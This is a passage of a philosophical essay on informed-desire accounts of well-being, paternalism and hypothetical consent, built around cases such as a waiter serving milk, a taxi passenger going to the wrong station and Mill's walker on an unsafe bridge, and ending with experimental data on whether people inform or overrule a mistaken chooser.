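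The theories of a person's good were never meant to supply the missing premise. Railton says that even a complete moral sceptic could accept his account of what is good for someone, and he gives a separate account of right and wrong. Sidgwick observed that calling conduct right includes a definite instruction to do it, but calling it good doesn't. Williams declined to assume that "there is a reason for him to" means the same as "he ought to". Williams's test also concerns Lonnie's reasons for drinking something, not the waiter's decision about what to serve.

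Harsanyi connected the two questions more closely, because he was a utilitarian and thought morality should promote the satisfaction of people's preferences. In his essay in Sen and Williams, he called it absurd to suppose that we are as obliged to help people satisfy utterly unreasonable wants as very reasonable ones. But he didn't think every true preference gives others a reason to help, and he excluded sadistic and malicious preferences, however well informed.

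Harsanyi also favoured *rule utilitarianism*, which judges general rules by their results instead of judging each act separately. He gave the example of promises. If everyone knew that people would break promises whenever that did slightly more good, nobody could rely on a promise, and people would stop doing useful things that depend on trust. Similarly, if waiters could change an order whenever they thought they knew better, customers couldn't count on getting what they asked for. Someone who shared Harsanyi's view could therefore think that milk is bad for Lonnie and still oppose a rule that lets waiters replace it.

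A defender of silent substitution could argue from the more modest premise that a waiter should protect a customer from harm when he can do so with almost no effort. This seems right, and it counts against bringing the milk without comment. But it doesn't favour bringing lemonade without comment, since the waiter can protect Lonnie just as well by telling him that milk will make him feel worse and offering him something else. Lonnie could send the lemonade back, but he would still wonder why the waiter had ignored his order.

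Railton's theory even gives the waiter a reason to explain. Lonnie-Plus needs no more information himself, but he might want an explanation if he were in Lonnie's place. Without one, Lonnie may drink the lemonade and recover but never connect the two, and he may order milk again in the next town. A waiter could have told him in one sentence what he learns by trial and error over several trips in the original story.

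Suppose the waiter tells Lonnie what the milk will do to him, and Lonnie says he still wants it. Railton thinks that if Lonnie learned the consequences of drinking it, he would no longer want to act on his craving. But Lonnie might not believe the waiter, or he might believe him and fail to imagine the stomach ache, like Sidgwick's champagne drinker. Or he might understand perfectly and care more about a taste of home, in which case the milk could be what he would want with full information. The waiter knows more about dehydration, but Lonnie is probably the better judge of how much that taste matters to him.

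The waiter should bring the milk, perhaps with some water. He doesn't need to work out which explanation is correct, because he has told Lonnie what he knows, the harm from one glass is probably modest, and the choice of drink is Lonnie's.

A barman should refuse to pour petrol for a customer who insists it is gin, but a waiter should serve Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, the milk he asks for. Yet the milk may also be bad for Lonnie, and he may also be refusing to believe the truth. Since both drinks can be bad for the person who orders them, a theory of what is good for a person can't explain why the two requests should be treated differently. The explanation has to include how dangerous the drink is and how unlikely it is that anyone who understood what was in the glass would still ask for it.

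## How much of a person's ignorance to correct

The taxi passenger who asks for the north station is wrong about her train, which leaves from the south station. Suppose she is going to the coast to see her sister, but doesn't know that her sister is coming by train to surprise her and will arrive at the north station at six. What the passenger would ask for if informed then depends on which of her mistakes we imagine correcting.

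| | She thinks her sister is at the coast | She knows her sister is coming |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks her train leaves from the north station | North station | North station |
| She knows her train leaves from the south station | South station | North station |

If the driver corrects only her belief about her own train, he will take her south, away from the person she wants to see. If he also corrects her belief about her sister, he will take her north, as she asked. Her belief about her sister isn't a mistaken premise, because she would still ask for the north station if somebody corrected that belief alone, but it determines whether the driver should go south.

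A full-information account would correct both beliefs and also fill in everything else the passenger doesn't know. She would know that her sister is coming to borrow money again, and how the evening would go at the coast, at home, and in cities she has never visited. She might then ask to go to the airport instead. The driver can't find out what she would ask for if she knew everything, and several philosophers doubt that the question has an answer.

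### Experiences that nobody can compare

Full-information accounts require knowing what all of a person's options would be like. In separate papers in the 1990s, Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that nobody could know this. Knowing what an experience is like usually takes having it, and having some experiences rules out others. In Sobel's example, someone who has kissed many people can't find out what a different first kiss would have been like for a person who had never kissed anyone.

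Rosati's version concerns character. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, contrasts choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, which leaves a person's tastes as they were, with choosing whether to become attentive and sympathetic or to live in "resolute obtuseness," which also involves choosing which sensibilities to develop. Most people could fully appreciate either life only if they already had the right character for it. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change personality so readily that she had none of her own on which to base a preference.

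Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. This reply does little to help a theory that defines a person's good as what this adviser would want, because its defenders need to be able to describe her. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, thinks the objection succeeds against Railton's theory as usually stated but believes another reading of the theory can avoid it.

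Correcting a single fact mostly avoids the problem. The passenger only has to learn which station her train leaves from. The driver needn't imagine her with experiences she has never had, such as seeing the sea.

Some people are mistaken about what an experience will be like. A customer may ask for a large tattoo because he thinks it will barely hurt. The tattooist can tell him otherwise, but he may not grasp how much it hurts until she has already begun the tattoo. She has only this one mistake to correct, though, and she can touch him with the needle for a second before he decides.

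### Accurate facts, vividly presented

Shemmer lists David Velleman and Allan Gibbard among the critics of full-information accounts. Velleman objected that the same facts can produce different desires depending on how someone presents them.

Suppose a passenger knows that trains are very safe. If she studied a table of accident rates, she would still want to catch the 6:10. If she spent an hour watching film of derailments, she might not board a train for months, even though the footage was accurate. Few people would conclude that catching the train had been bad for her all along.

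Brandt wanted people to confront the facts as vividly as possible, which seems to favour the film. A defender could add that she must see the safe arrivals just as vividly, but there are a great many of them. Brandt admitted that people can't hold every feature of their options in mind adequately, or even equally, at the same time. Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* quotes his conclusion that we should do our best, and that we necessarily fall short of ideal rationality because of "this finite capacity of our minds".

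Another defence, choosing whichever presentation gives each fact its proper weight, is circular. Someone would have to decide how much weight a derailment deserves before consulting the passenger's informed desires, but the theory uses those desires to determine that weight.

The driver has much less room to influence his passenger when he tells her "your train leaves from the south station." She would probably go south however he said it. Presentation matters more when the single fact is a risk. Hearing that a train "runs late one day in five" may put off a passenger who would happily take it if told that it is on time four days in five. A helper who has to correct someone's idea of a risk therefore still faces Velleman's problem, though he can give both versions in a few seconds.

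### When the informed person is somebody else

Learning everything would change a person's desires as well as their beliefs. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving complicated theorems. That self may want to work on a difficult problem, but his wish has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life good.

Railton's Lonnie-Plus, who already knows everything, has no use for a leaflet about dehydration, but the ailing Lonnie might still need one. Concluding from Lonnie-Plus's case that Lonnie shouldn't read it would be an example of what philosophers call the *conditional fallacy*, which is asking what would be true under some condition when meeting that condition would change the thing in question.

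Railton tried to avoid this problem by asking what the informed person would want their uninformed self to want. Shemmer thinks this leaves the adviser without a standard for giving advice. People can want things for others that don't benefit those others, as when John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. If a man's informed self wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, Shemmer says, the informed self has a perverse desire to see the actual self suffer. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means trying to promote someone's well-being, which the theory is meant to define.

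Shemmer proposes that the adviser must be able to justify the advice, at least in principle, to the actual person or to someone that person has good reason to trust. He imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The convert would like the actual person to follow him, but that person may have no good reason to. Shemmer thinks Railton's theory is best read with the justification requirement, but that even then it fails to match our ordinary idea of well-being.

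Rosati raised a related worry that people might not care what their informed selves wanted. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself wants him to. In a more serious case, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self has to empathize with the friends to understand the discomfort this causes, but if the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what that self wants and could say it isn't really her. Rosati wasn't sure how damaging this worry was. She allowed that the informed self might still have authority if its viewpoint addressed the concerns that led the woman to look for advice.

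According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the philosopher Don Loeb framed the difficulty as a choice between two principles. The first makes a person's good depend on what she desires, and the second makes it depend on how well she understands the facts. A theory that keeps giving her more information to satisfy the second principle risks turning her into a different person from the one whose desires matter under the first.

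A passenger who has just learned about a timetable is still the same person and wants what she wanted a minute ago. The driver therefore doesn't have to rely on the goodwill of an imaginary adviser, and he can justify the drive south to her in one sentence.

The conditional fallacy can still arise with a single fact. Suppose the driver knows that the passenger's sister is coming, and the passenger loves surprises. If he imagines the passenger knowing this too, he is imagining someone who can no longer be surprised. He would do better to ask Railton's question, which is what an informed version of her would want for her uninformed self. That informed version may want him to drive to the north station and say nothing about the sister.

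### Why correct a desire at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should want to correct them. He argued that it makes sense to charge a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and the batteries wouldn't matter. Likewise, correcting a person's desires seems sensible if they are a guide to what is good for that person, but not if they make it good. Enoch concluded that theories based on actual desires have a natural justification but give the wrong answers, and that using informed desires instead improves the answers but loses the justification.

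Sobel replies that the correction does aim at facts that are already there, but these are facts about what an option would be like, not about its value. He describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, although they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. In a sense, she wants the marriage she falsely imagines, not the one she would have. Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose full information to rig the answers, since a common complaint about it is that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want. Enoch suggests that only a person's actual desires connect her with her own good, but Sobel points out that visitors to a town happily ask the locals which restaurants are good. Enoch responded to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

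Enoch's challenge barely affects the taxi driver, because the passenger's wishes don't determine where the train leaves from. Her belief about the station is like the watch with flat batteries, and the driver can correct it without changing her desire to see her sister. Donald Hubin defended uncorrected desires in a similar way, by counting only what people want for its own sake and treating other information as information about the means. Enoch objected that this restriction also needs a justification, since it too counts some desires and ignores others. The passenger supplied that justification herself when she explained that she wants to go to the station to catch the train. The bride's case is harder because she may want to marry this man for its own sake. Correcting her would then change her aim, and a friend who relied on her corrected desire would need something like Sobel's reply.

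In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) gives a formula for the view he illustrated with the cherry pie, on which nobody's desires need correcting. It adds up a person's satisfied desires, weighted by their strength, and subtracts the frustrated ones, counting only desires for things wanted for their own sake. In one of his cases, a thirsty man wants to drink from a river that he doesn't know is polluted. Suppose that quenching his thirst counts as 5, staying thirsty counts as −5, and getting sick would frustrate other desires worth 20. He ends up at −15 if he drinks and −5 if he doesn't, so the formula counts drinking as worse for him overall without correcting any of his desires.

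Heathwood argues that quenching the thirst is still good in itself by comparing the two lives up to a few minutes after the choice, before any sickness begins. At that point, the man who drank has everything the other man has, plus a satisfied desire and some enjoyment.

This seems right about the river, but the theory depends on distinguishing what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means. *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* stays neutral on whether to exclude desires for means, partly because Parfit found the two kinds of desire hard to tell apart. It also cites Mark Murphy's suggestion that there may be no desires for mere means at all. Murphy, like Heathwood, defends a theory based on actual desires, and if he is right about means, Heathwood has no such desires to exclude.

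Heathwood's theory doesn't save the taxi driver much work, either. It leaves the passenger's desires uncorrected, but how well her evening goes depends on everything that actually happens, including where her sister is. By that measure she should go to the north station even if she learns nothing more, but the driver needs to know a great deal to work that out.

### Stopping partway

Most of these objections apply to full information, not to information in general. Norlin makes this point about Rosati, who argues against theories about a person who knows everything about her options. Rosati might accept a theory about a person who knows everything she is capable of knowing. She writes about "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Williams required even less, since, as Sobel notes, he asked only that people be free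 of false beliefs.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, takes a middle position of this kind. He defends only *informed* preferences as a measure of how well someone's life is going. These are the preferences people are able to form from accurate information and careful judgement about their options. They fall between the preferences people happen to have and the *ideal* preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities.

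His critics include the economist Robert Sugden, who sees no psychological basis for the idea that we each have an "inner rational agent" with consistent, well-informed preferences. Fumagalli answers that we can check whether a preference rests on accurate information without assuming that such an agent exists. He cites the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who compare a person's choices in different settings. On their approach, one option is clearly better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices vary, the comparison is normally indeterminate, but economists can set aside a choice that rests on a demonstrable mistake about the options. Suppose the passenger has travelled to the coast from the south station every month, but today asked for the north station after misreading the timetable. Today's choice needn't count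 in the comparison.

Fumagalli adds that the amount of information a person needs may vary with the person and the choice. This is plausible, since a bride needs to know more than a taxi passenger, but it doesn't settle how much of the passenger's ignorance the driver should correct. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems could have lives that go well or badly, mentions a version of the theory in which the idealized self knows "the relevant facts". This version doesn't settle the question either, because the sister's train is relevant only if the passenger cares more about her sister than about the coast.

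A workable rule for a helper is to correct all the mistakes he knows of that could change the request, together rather than one at a time, and to leave what the person cares about unchanged. Under this rule, the driver goes north if he knows about the sister and south if he doesn't. Going south would be wrong, but he can't act on facts he doesn't suspect. If there is a one in ten chance that some hidden fact would reverse the passenger's answer, going south is still right nine times in ten.

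Correcting the mistakes together also prevents a kind of manipulation. Suppose the driver knows about both trains and wants the longer fare to the south station. If he mentions only her train, she will choose to go south herself. Everything he says is true, but he has influenced her choice by deciding which of her mistakes to leave uncorrected.

Asking her what she would do if her train left from somewhere else wouldn't solve the problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should learn from human feedback, assesses a proposal to ask people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. It calls this "a genuine improvement" on asking only for their immediate reactions, but a partial one, because accuracy still depends on what people prefer rather than on the facts, and their existing beliefs can distort their answers. The passenger would say "the south station"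 because she still assumes her sister is at the coast.

If the driver actually tells her about the train, she can find out more, which the passenger he imagines can't do. She may ring her sister to say she'll be late, and her sister will have to admit where she is.

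## A walker on an unsafe bridge, paternalism and hypothetical consent

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill considered a man who is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, when there is no time to warn him. Mill thought that an official, or anyone else nearby, could seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man "does not desire to fall into the river."

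But the man does desire to cross the bridge, and whoever seizes him prevents that. Mill is counting only what the man would still want if he knew about the danger. On its own, this reason would permit far more than Mill intended. The taxi passenger doesn't desire to miss her train, so by this reasoning neither a driver who silently took her to the other station nor a stranger who dragged her off the wrong platform would infringe her liberty.

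Mill avoids this result by allowing force only when the harm is certain and there is no time for a warning. If there is only a danger of harm, he says, nobody but the man himself can judge whether his motive is strong enough to justify the risk. Other people should warn him and let him go on, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. Suppose the bridge has a one in twenty chance of collapsing, and the man's mother is dying on the other side. A passer-by may know more about the timbers than he does but can't tell him how much it matters to reach her.

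Mill similarly thinks the law may require a warning label on poisons, because he assumes that a buyer "cannot wish not to know" what is in the bottle. But if the law always required a doctor's certificate, people with legitimate uses for poison would have to pay more for it and sometimes couldn't get it at all.

Mill doesn't discuss a case where the bridge is merely risky and there is no time to warn the man before he steps onto it. Holding him for the few seconds a warning takes seems consistent with Mill's reasoning, because the man still decides whether to take the risk.

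### Soft and hard paternalism

On Gerald Dworkin's definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interfering with someone without their consent, whether by act or omission, is paternalistic only if the sole reason is a belief that it will do them good. Seizing the walker fits this definition unless Mill is right that it doesn't really infringe his liberty. A taxi driver who takes the passenger to the wrong station for a bigger fare wrongs her by cheating her, not by being paternalistic.

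Joel Feinberg's soft paternalism, a position about criminal law, depends on whether a person is acting voluntarily. Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005) explains that Feinberg thought preventing self-harm was a good reason to prohibit conduct only when the conduct was "less than substantially voluntary". Nobody forces the walker onto the bridge, but he isn't voluntarily risking its collapse, because he thinks it is sound. Feinberg questioned whether soft paternalism should count as paternalism.

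In Dworkin's version of the case, the walker speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows the bridge is damaged. If he knows, and wants to kill himself, the soft paternalist must let him go. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him even then.

The soft paternalist therefore grabs the walker so that somebody can ask him what he wants, whereas Mill relies on a prediction of what he wants. The difference matters if the walker has a reason for crossing that nobody guessed.

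Dworkin also distinguishes *weak* paternalism, which interferes only with a person's means of achieving their own ends, from *strong* paternalism, which also interferes with ends that seem mistaken. A weak paternalist could force a driver who values safety above convenience to wear a seatbelt, but a soft paternalist would object if the driver knew the risk and had voluntarily left it off.

### What the walker would have agreed to

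In another version of the case, the walker refuses to be held. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, imagines restraining someone who doesn't share his language while an interpreter is on the way. Restraining people normally requires their consent. The natural defence of restraining the walker is that he would have consented, or changed his plans, if he had known the bridge was unsafe. Philosophers call this *hypothetical consent*, and Enoch defends it against two objections.

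The first objection is that hypothetical consent isn't consent. To consent is to use a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. If a man would have agreed to lend his neighbour his boat but hasn't done so, the neighbour doesn't have his permission to take it. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which doesn't quench anyone's thirst, adapting the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

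The second objection, which Enoch calls the *Transitivity Argument*, is that hypothetical consent does no work even when the conclusion it supports is right. Applied to the bridge, it runs as follows:

1. Holding the walker is permissible in virtue of his hypothetical consent.
2. He would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as his wish to stay alive.
3. The "in virtue of" relation is transitive, so if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
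4. Therefore, holding him is permissible in virtue of his wish to stay alive.
5. Therefore, his hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

The second premise is hard to reject. The walker would presumably have some reason for agreeing, and we imagine him knowing about the bridge so that he can respond to such reasons. Enoch thinks rejecting the third premise would also need a good explanation, though he sees a possible equivocation. Suppose the walker would turn back only because a fortune-teller once told him to avoid damaged bridges. The fortune-teller's advice explains why he would consent but doesn't justify holding him. "In virtue of" would then mean "caused by" in the second premise and "justified by" in the first, so the two premises couldn't be combined.

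Enoch mostly sets such cases aside and grants the argument as far as step 4. He objects to the move from 4 to 5 with an analogy from chemistry. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a biologist wants to explain an effect that any soluble substance would have had, solubility is a better explanation than the particular structure. Similarly, the walker might agree to be held because he fears death, because he has children, or because he wants to finish a philosophy paper. If any of these reasons would do, the person holding him needs to know only that he would agree, not why.

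This reply doesn't prove that hypothetical consent matters, and Enoch says that it works better for some conditions than for others. "If he had known about the bridge" is a promising condition, because it doesn't matter why the walker would change his plans. "If he had been rational" is less promising, because working out what a rational person would agree to may already involve judging the reasons for and against. It is therefore easier to defend a helper who corrects a single fact than one who appeals to a perfectly rational version of the person.

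Even if the Transitivity Argument succeeded, hypothetical consent could still be useful evidence. Someone who asks "What would Jesus do?" needn't believe that an act is right because Jesus would do it. Enoch reports the philosopher Tom Dougherty's suggestion that when we gently touch a sleeping train passenger to wake them at the last stop, our guess that they would agree may merely be evidence that the touch is all right. Enoch thinks that in more serious cases, such as the bridge, we usually want hypothetical consent to be more than evidence.

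### Having the say and living by one's commitments

To answer the first objection, Enoch asks why actual consent matters. People want water to quench their thirst, and hypothetical water can't do that. But if people care about consent for a reason that hypothetical consent can also satisfy, the comparison with water fails. He finds two reasons for caring about consent, both called autonomy.

One is *non-alienation*, living in accordance with one's own deep commitments. Enoch describes two patients who refuse a blood transfusion. The first refuses because she is a Christian Scientist, a faith central to how she sees herself. The second refuses because he is afraid of needles, a fear he wishes he didn't have. A doctor who gives the transfusions anyway overrides both refusals, but in the first case she also violates the patient's deep commitments. Enoch isn't sure whether the doctor may treat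 the frightened patient, but he is sure that treating the Christian Scientist is more troubling, and he thinks this would still be true if both were unconscious.

The other reason is *sovereignty*, which Enoch (2020) defines in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* as having the last word on a matter. In his 2017 example, his daughter is worried about his health and won't pass him the salt. He tells her that he understands the risk, that it is his body, and that he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, even though none of his deep commitments is at stake.

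Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation because a person's commitments exist whether or not anyone asks about them. The walker wants to live even as he walks towards the bridge, so stopping him fits that commitment. Sovereignty requires his own decision to settle the matter, and a decision he never made can't do this, however accurately someone else predicts it. If the decision about the salt is Enoch's and he has made it, what he would have decided under other conditions is "neither here nor there".

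The distinction also explains why hypothetical consent seems much worse in some settings. Enoch thinks that once a person has said no to sex, no claim about what they would have agreed to can make it permissible, because having the final say matters so much there. Similarly, a dictatorship would still be a dictatorship even if its laws happened to match everyone's commitments.

The boundary isn't always sharp. Suppose a composer appears to have written a wrong note. Someone who corrects it may be respecting her sovereignty, since she presumably didn't mean to write it. But if she insists that the note is right, nobody can plausibly claim to respect her sovereignty by changing it.

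Enoch doesn't return to the bridge after drawing this distinction, and the salt example is an imperfect guide to it because he knew the health risk when he asked for the salt, whereas the walker doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. If the salt cellar contained sugar, his daughter could surely hold on to it long enough to tell him. The walker has decided only to cross a bridge he believes is sound, so holding him until he understands the danger overrides very little. Turning him back for good would make the decision about the danger for him, and hypothetical consent can't make up for that.

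### Five responses at a locked gate

Suppose the bridge has a gate, and the walker asks the keeper to unlock it. The keeper knows a beam has rotted through. There is a safe footbridge half a mile downstream.

If the keeper silently obeys, the walker decides about the gate without knowing the one fact that would change his mind, and the keeper can't defend himself by saying the walker accepted the risk. If the keeper warns him instead, the walker still decides, and he can now choose in a way that protects what he cares about. He can also correct the keeper if, for example, he has just met the carpenters who replaced the beam.

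Delaying the walker makes sense when he and the keeper share no language and an interpreter is coming. He can still decide for himself after ten minutes, but after ten hours he may have missed the funeral he was walking to, and the keeper has in effect decided for him. A keeper who could explain the danger but pretends to have lost the key is lying to gain time he doesn't need.

It is less clear whether declining to help interferes with anyone. In *Paternalism and Rights*, Groll (2018) describes Fatima, who is losing her hearing at loud concerts and ignores her doctors' warnings. She can get to tonight's concert only in her friend Rob's car, and he knows she would take it without permission, so he hides his keys. Many people would call this paternalistic even though the car is his. Groll argues that Rob also wrongs her. On his view, competent adults have a right that nobody else act solely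 or overridingly for their good without their authorization. He adds that people usually authorize presents and surprise parties implicitly.

The right Groll describes explains why Rob's concern might annoy Fatima, but it makes whether a refusal is wrong depend heavily on the motive. If Rob kept the keys from her because he disliked lending his car, he would not violate that right. He might also refuse because he doesn't want to play a part in damaging her hearing, which is a reason about his own conduct as well as her good. Mill allowed people to advise, persuade or avoid someone whose conduct they disapproved of, and refusing someone a favour seems close to avoiding them.

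Whether a gatekeeper interferes with a walker by refusing to open a bridge depends partly on whether the walker has a claim on his help. A farmer who won't open a private bridge is withholding a favour, but a keeper employed to open a public one is blocking a route the walker is entitled to use, which looks much more like interference. Dworkin's entry describes a similar case, in which a father distrusts one child with money and leaves it to another to spend in the first child's interests. The first child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to say that the father interfered with anything.

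Either keeper should explain his refusal, because otherwise the walker will still believe the bridge is safe and may climb over the gate. If he hears the reason and still wants to cross, under soft paternalism the keeper may not hold him back, but that doesn't mean a farmer has to fetch the key.

The keeper would be making a silent substitution if he pointed downstream to the footbridge and said "the bridge is that way". In fog, the walker might cross it without ever discovering that it was a different bridge. He would arrive safely, as he would have wanted, so the keeper would have served his deep commitments, but the keeper would also have lied to him and chosen his route. Leading him there in daylight without explaining would deceive him less, and he could at least stop and object.

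There may be a further loss. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch (2023) discusses *nudges*, which steer people by arranging their choices, such as by putting salads at eye level in a cafeteria. A nudge leaves people the last word and may help them live as they really want to, but it still seems not to fully respect their autonomy. Enoch explains this by arguing that full autonomy requires a connection between having the last word and living by one's commitments. People must live by their commitments *because* they had the say. Knowledge requires a similar connection. Someone who looks at a stopped clock at exactly the right moment has a true belief about the time, but only by luck, so they don't know the time. Similarly, the walker's safe crossing fits what he cares about only because the keeper chose well.

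People may also care about being asked. Enoch cites Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend a book if asked, but would resent someone borrowing it without asking. Enoch suggests we might consider what an ideal adviser would recommend doing to the colleague as he actually is, which is presumably to ask him. Likewise, the walker may be happy to use the footbridge and still want the keeper to tell him why.

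If the keeper can't make himself understood and the walker is already heading for a gap in the fence, pointing him downstream is better than letting him fall and gentler than seizing him. The keeper should then explain as soon as he can.

### When the helper knows one more fact

Some philosophers think paternalism is wrong because it involves a low opinion of someone's judgment. Seana Shiffrin's definition, which Groll quotes, covers acts and omissions in which one person substitutes her judgment or agency for another's, on matters within the other's legitimate control, because she considers hers superior in some respect. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, discusses Jonathan Quong's view that a paternalist judges someone to lack the capacity to advance their own interests effectively, and so fails to treat them as free and equal. Nicolas Cornell argues in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*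 (2015) that paternalism is wrong in the way that an insult is, because the act expresses that the other person can't make good judgments for herself.

None of this seems to fit a keeper who simply knows about the beam. He needn't think the walker is foolish or weak-willed, since an engineer who hadn't seen the rot would make the same mistake. Turner argues that making an error is different from lacking an ability, and quotes Peter de Marneffe's remark that "errors in practical judgment are normal". The walker may not even have made an error of judgment, since he could be reasoning well from what he has seen.

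Shiffrin's definition is broader than Quong's, since the keeper may regard his judgment as superior "in some respect" merely because he knows more about the beam. But if he warns the walker, he is giving the walker information to judge with, not substituting his judgment for the walker's.

Silent substitution is different when the keeper could easily speak. The walker might reasonably ask why he didn't. The keeper may have been shy or lazy, or they may have had no common language, but one likely reason is that he didn't trust the walker to respond sensibly to the news. Withholding the fact can therefore insult the walker's judgment, even though merely knowing it doesn't.

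The low opinion may also be correct. If the walker has ignored three warnings this month and had to be rescued from the river each time, the keeper has good evidence that he takes foolish risks. Critics of Quong doubt that holding or acting on a well-supported belief can be wrong just because the belief is unflattering. Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, argue that a belief can't by itself wrong the person it is about. Turner adds that people have equal moral status whatever their abilities, so recognizing someone's poor judgment doesn't deny that status. Recognizing it may lower the person's standing in other people's eyes, which he considers a real but separate danger.

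Cornell's account avoids the objection about beliefs because it concerns what an act expresses, and even a true remark can be insulting. It is less able to explain the case of the walker who crosses in the fog and never finds out what the keeper did, since he receives no message and has no occasion to feel insulted. Sovereignty better explains what is wrong in that case, because the keeper made a decision that belonged to the walker, whatever the keeper thought of the walker's judgment.

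## Experiments on helping people who have the odds wrong

Philosophers usually test their views about the walker on the bridge against their own intuitions. Economists have put ordinary people in the helper's position, with real money depending on their decisions. In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) did this with more than 14,000 Americans.

Each helper decided for a chooser, a worker on an online labour platform who was due a bonus. The bonus could be a safe $4 or a lottery that paid $10 or nothing with equal probability. The chooser preferred the lottery because they had its odds wrong, and would have preferred the $4 if they had known the correct odds. The researchers had asked workers which they preferred with the wrong odds and with the correct ones, and used only those who switched. The helper knew all this, so they did not have to guess what the chooser would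 request if informed.

The first study had 8,004 helpers. Half could tell the chooser the correct odds and let them choose. The other half could take the choice away and give the chooser the $4. If a helper did nothing, the chooser was left with the lottery. Each helper made one decision, and the researchers carried out one in five of those decisions.

| Source of the mistake | Would inform the chooser | Would impose the $4 |
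|---|---|---|
| The chooser miscalculated | 85.9% | 33.5% |
| The chooser received wrong information | 87.5% | 30.0% |

The researchers call informing a soft intervention and imposing a hard one. These labels don't match soft and hard paternalism. A soft paternalist could accept imposing the $4 if there were no way to inform the chooser, because the chooser's preference for the lottery rests on ignorance.

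Helpers acted much the same whoever had caused the chooser's mistake. They were 3.5 percentage points less likely to impose the $4 on a chooser who had received wrong information than on one who had made the mistake alone, and the difference in how often they informed the chooser was too small to distinguish from chance. By this standard, a taxi driver should treat a passenger who misread the timetable much like one whom a station clerk misled. Republicans and other helpers also made very similar decisions.

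The large majority for informing is unsurprising, since telling the chooser cost the helper nothing and was sure to work. The helpers who could only impose faced a harder choice. In the rough calculation about Fred's boxes, leaving the chooser with the lottery scores 0 and imposing the $4 scores 1 − *s*, where *s* is the penalty for overriding someone unasked. A helper who agreed that the $4 was better for the chooser but refused to impose it was acting as if *s* were greater than 1, whereas the calculation for Fred used 0.1.

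But helpers could also refuse because they thought the lottery was better. It pays $5 on average, a dollar more than the safe bonus, so a helper who doesn't mind risk might think the mistake had led the chooser to the better option.

### Separating freedom from the outcome

The second study, with 6,033 new helpers, addressed this by adding a group who had to give the chooser either the $4 or the lottery and couldn't let the chooser decide. In this group, 69.8 percent gave the $4. The rest gave the lottery to someone they knew would reject it if informed. Helpers who were less willing to take risks themselves were more likely to give the $4. In the two groups that repeated the first study, 82.5 percent informed the chooser and 35.4 percent imposed the $4.

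Bartling and colleagues used these three percentages to estimate how common two types of helper are. A *welfarist* intervenes whenever they think it will make the chooser better off, regardless of its effect on the chooser's freedom. A *libertarian paternalist* wants the chooser to get what the chooser would prefer if informed, but won't take the choice away. The estimates assume that helpers never reject an intervention they think would improve the chooser's welfare without reducing the chooser's freedom, and never make one they think would reduce welfare without increasing freedom.

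- The 35.4 percent who imposed the $4 represent welfarists who accept the chooser's informed preference.
- Another 34.4 percent are libertarian paternalists. This is the 69.8 percent who thought the $4 was better minus the 35.4 percent who would impose it.
- The 17.5 percent who wouldn't even inform the chooser represent welfarists who think the lottery is better.
- The remaining 12.7 percent fit neither type. They think the lottery is better but would still tell the chooser the odds, apparently because they value an informed choice more than the outcome.

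About half of the helpers are therefore welfarists, and about a third are libertarian paternalists. Bartling and colleagues reported roughly the same proportions in a 2025 revision. The libertarian paternalists help form both majorities, joining one group of welfarists in favouring informing and the other group in opposing the imposed $4.

These types are inferred, because each helper made only one of the decisions. The 17.5 percent is the least reliable estimate. The model assumes that informing people never reduces their freedom, so it counts a helper who considers any unasked interference rude among those who think the lottery is better. Careless answers would also distort the estimates. If one helper in five answered at random, then among the rest about 91 percent would inform, 32 percent would impose and 75 percent would give the $4. The same arithmetic would then produce 43 percent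 libertarian paternalists and only 9 percent welfarists who favour the lottery. One in five is probably too many, since helpers had to pass an attention check. The gap between informing and imposing is much more reliable than the shares of each type.

The worst that could happen to a chooser was missing out on $4, so we also can't infer that two-thirds of Americans would let the walker fall into the river. The children who heard about Alex's leaking cup mostly expected a helper to switch cups, perhaps partly because such a cup is useless for drinking, whereas a lottery ticket may still pay out.

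Helpers' decisions seem to reflect their wider attitudes. Those who declined to impose the $4 were more likely to reject the idea that governments can sometimes improve people's lives by restricting their freedom.

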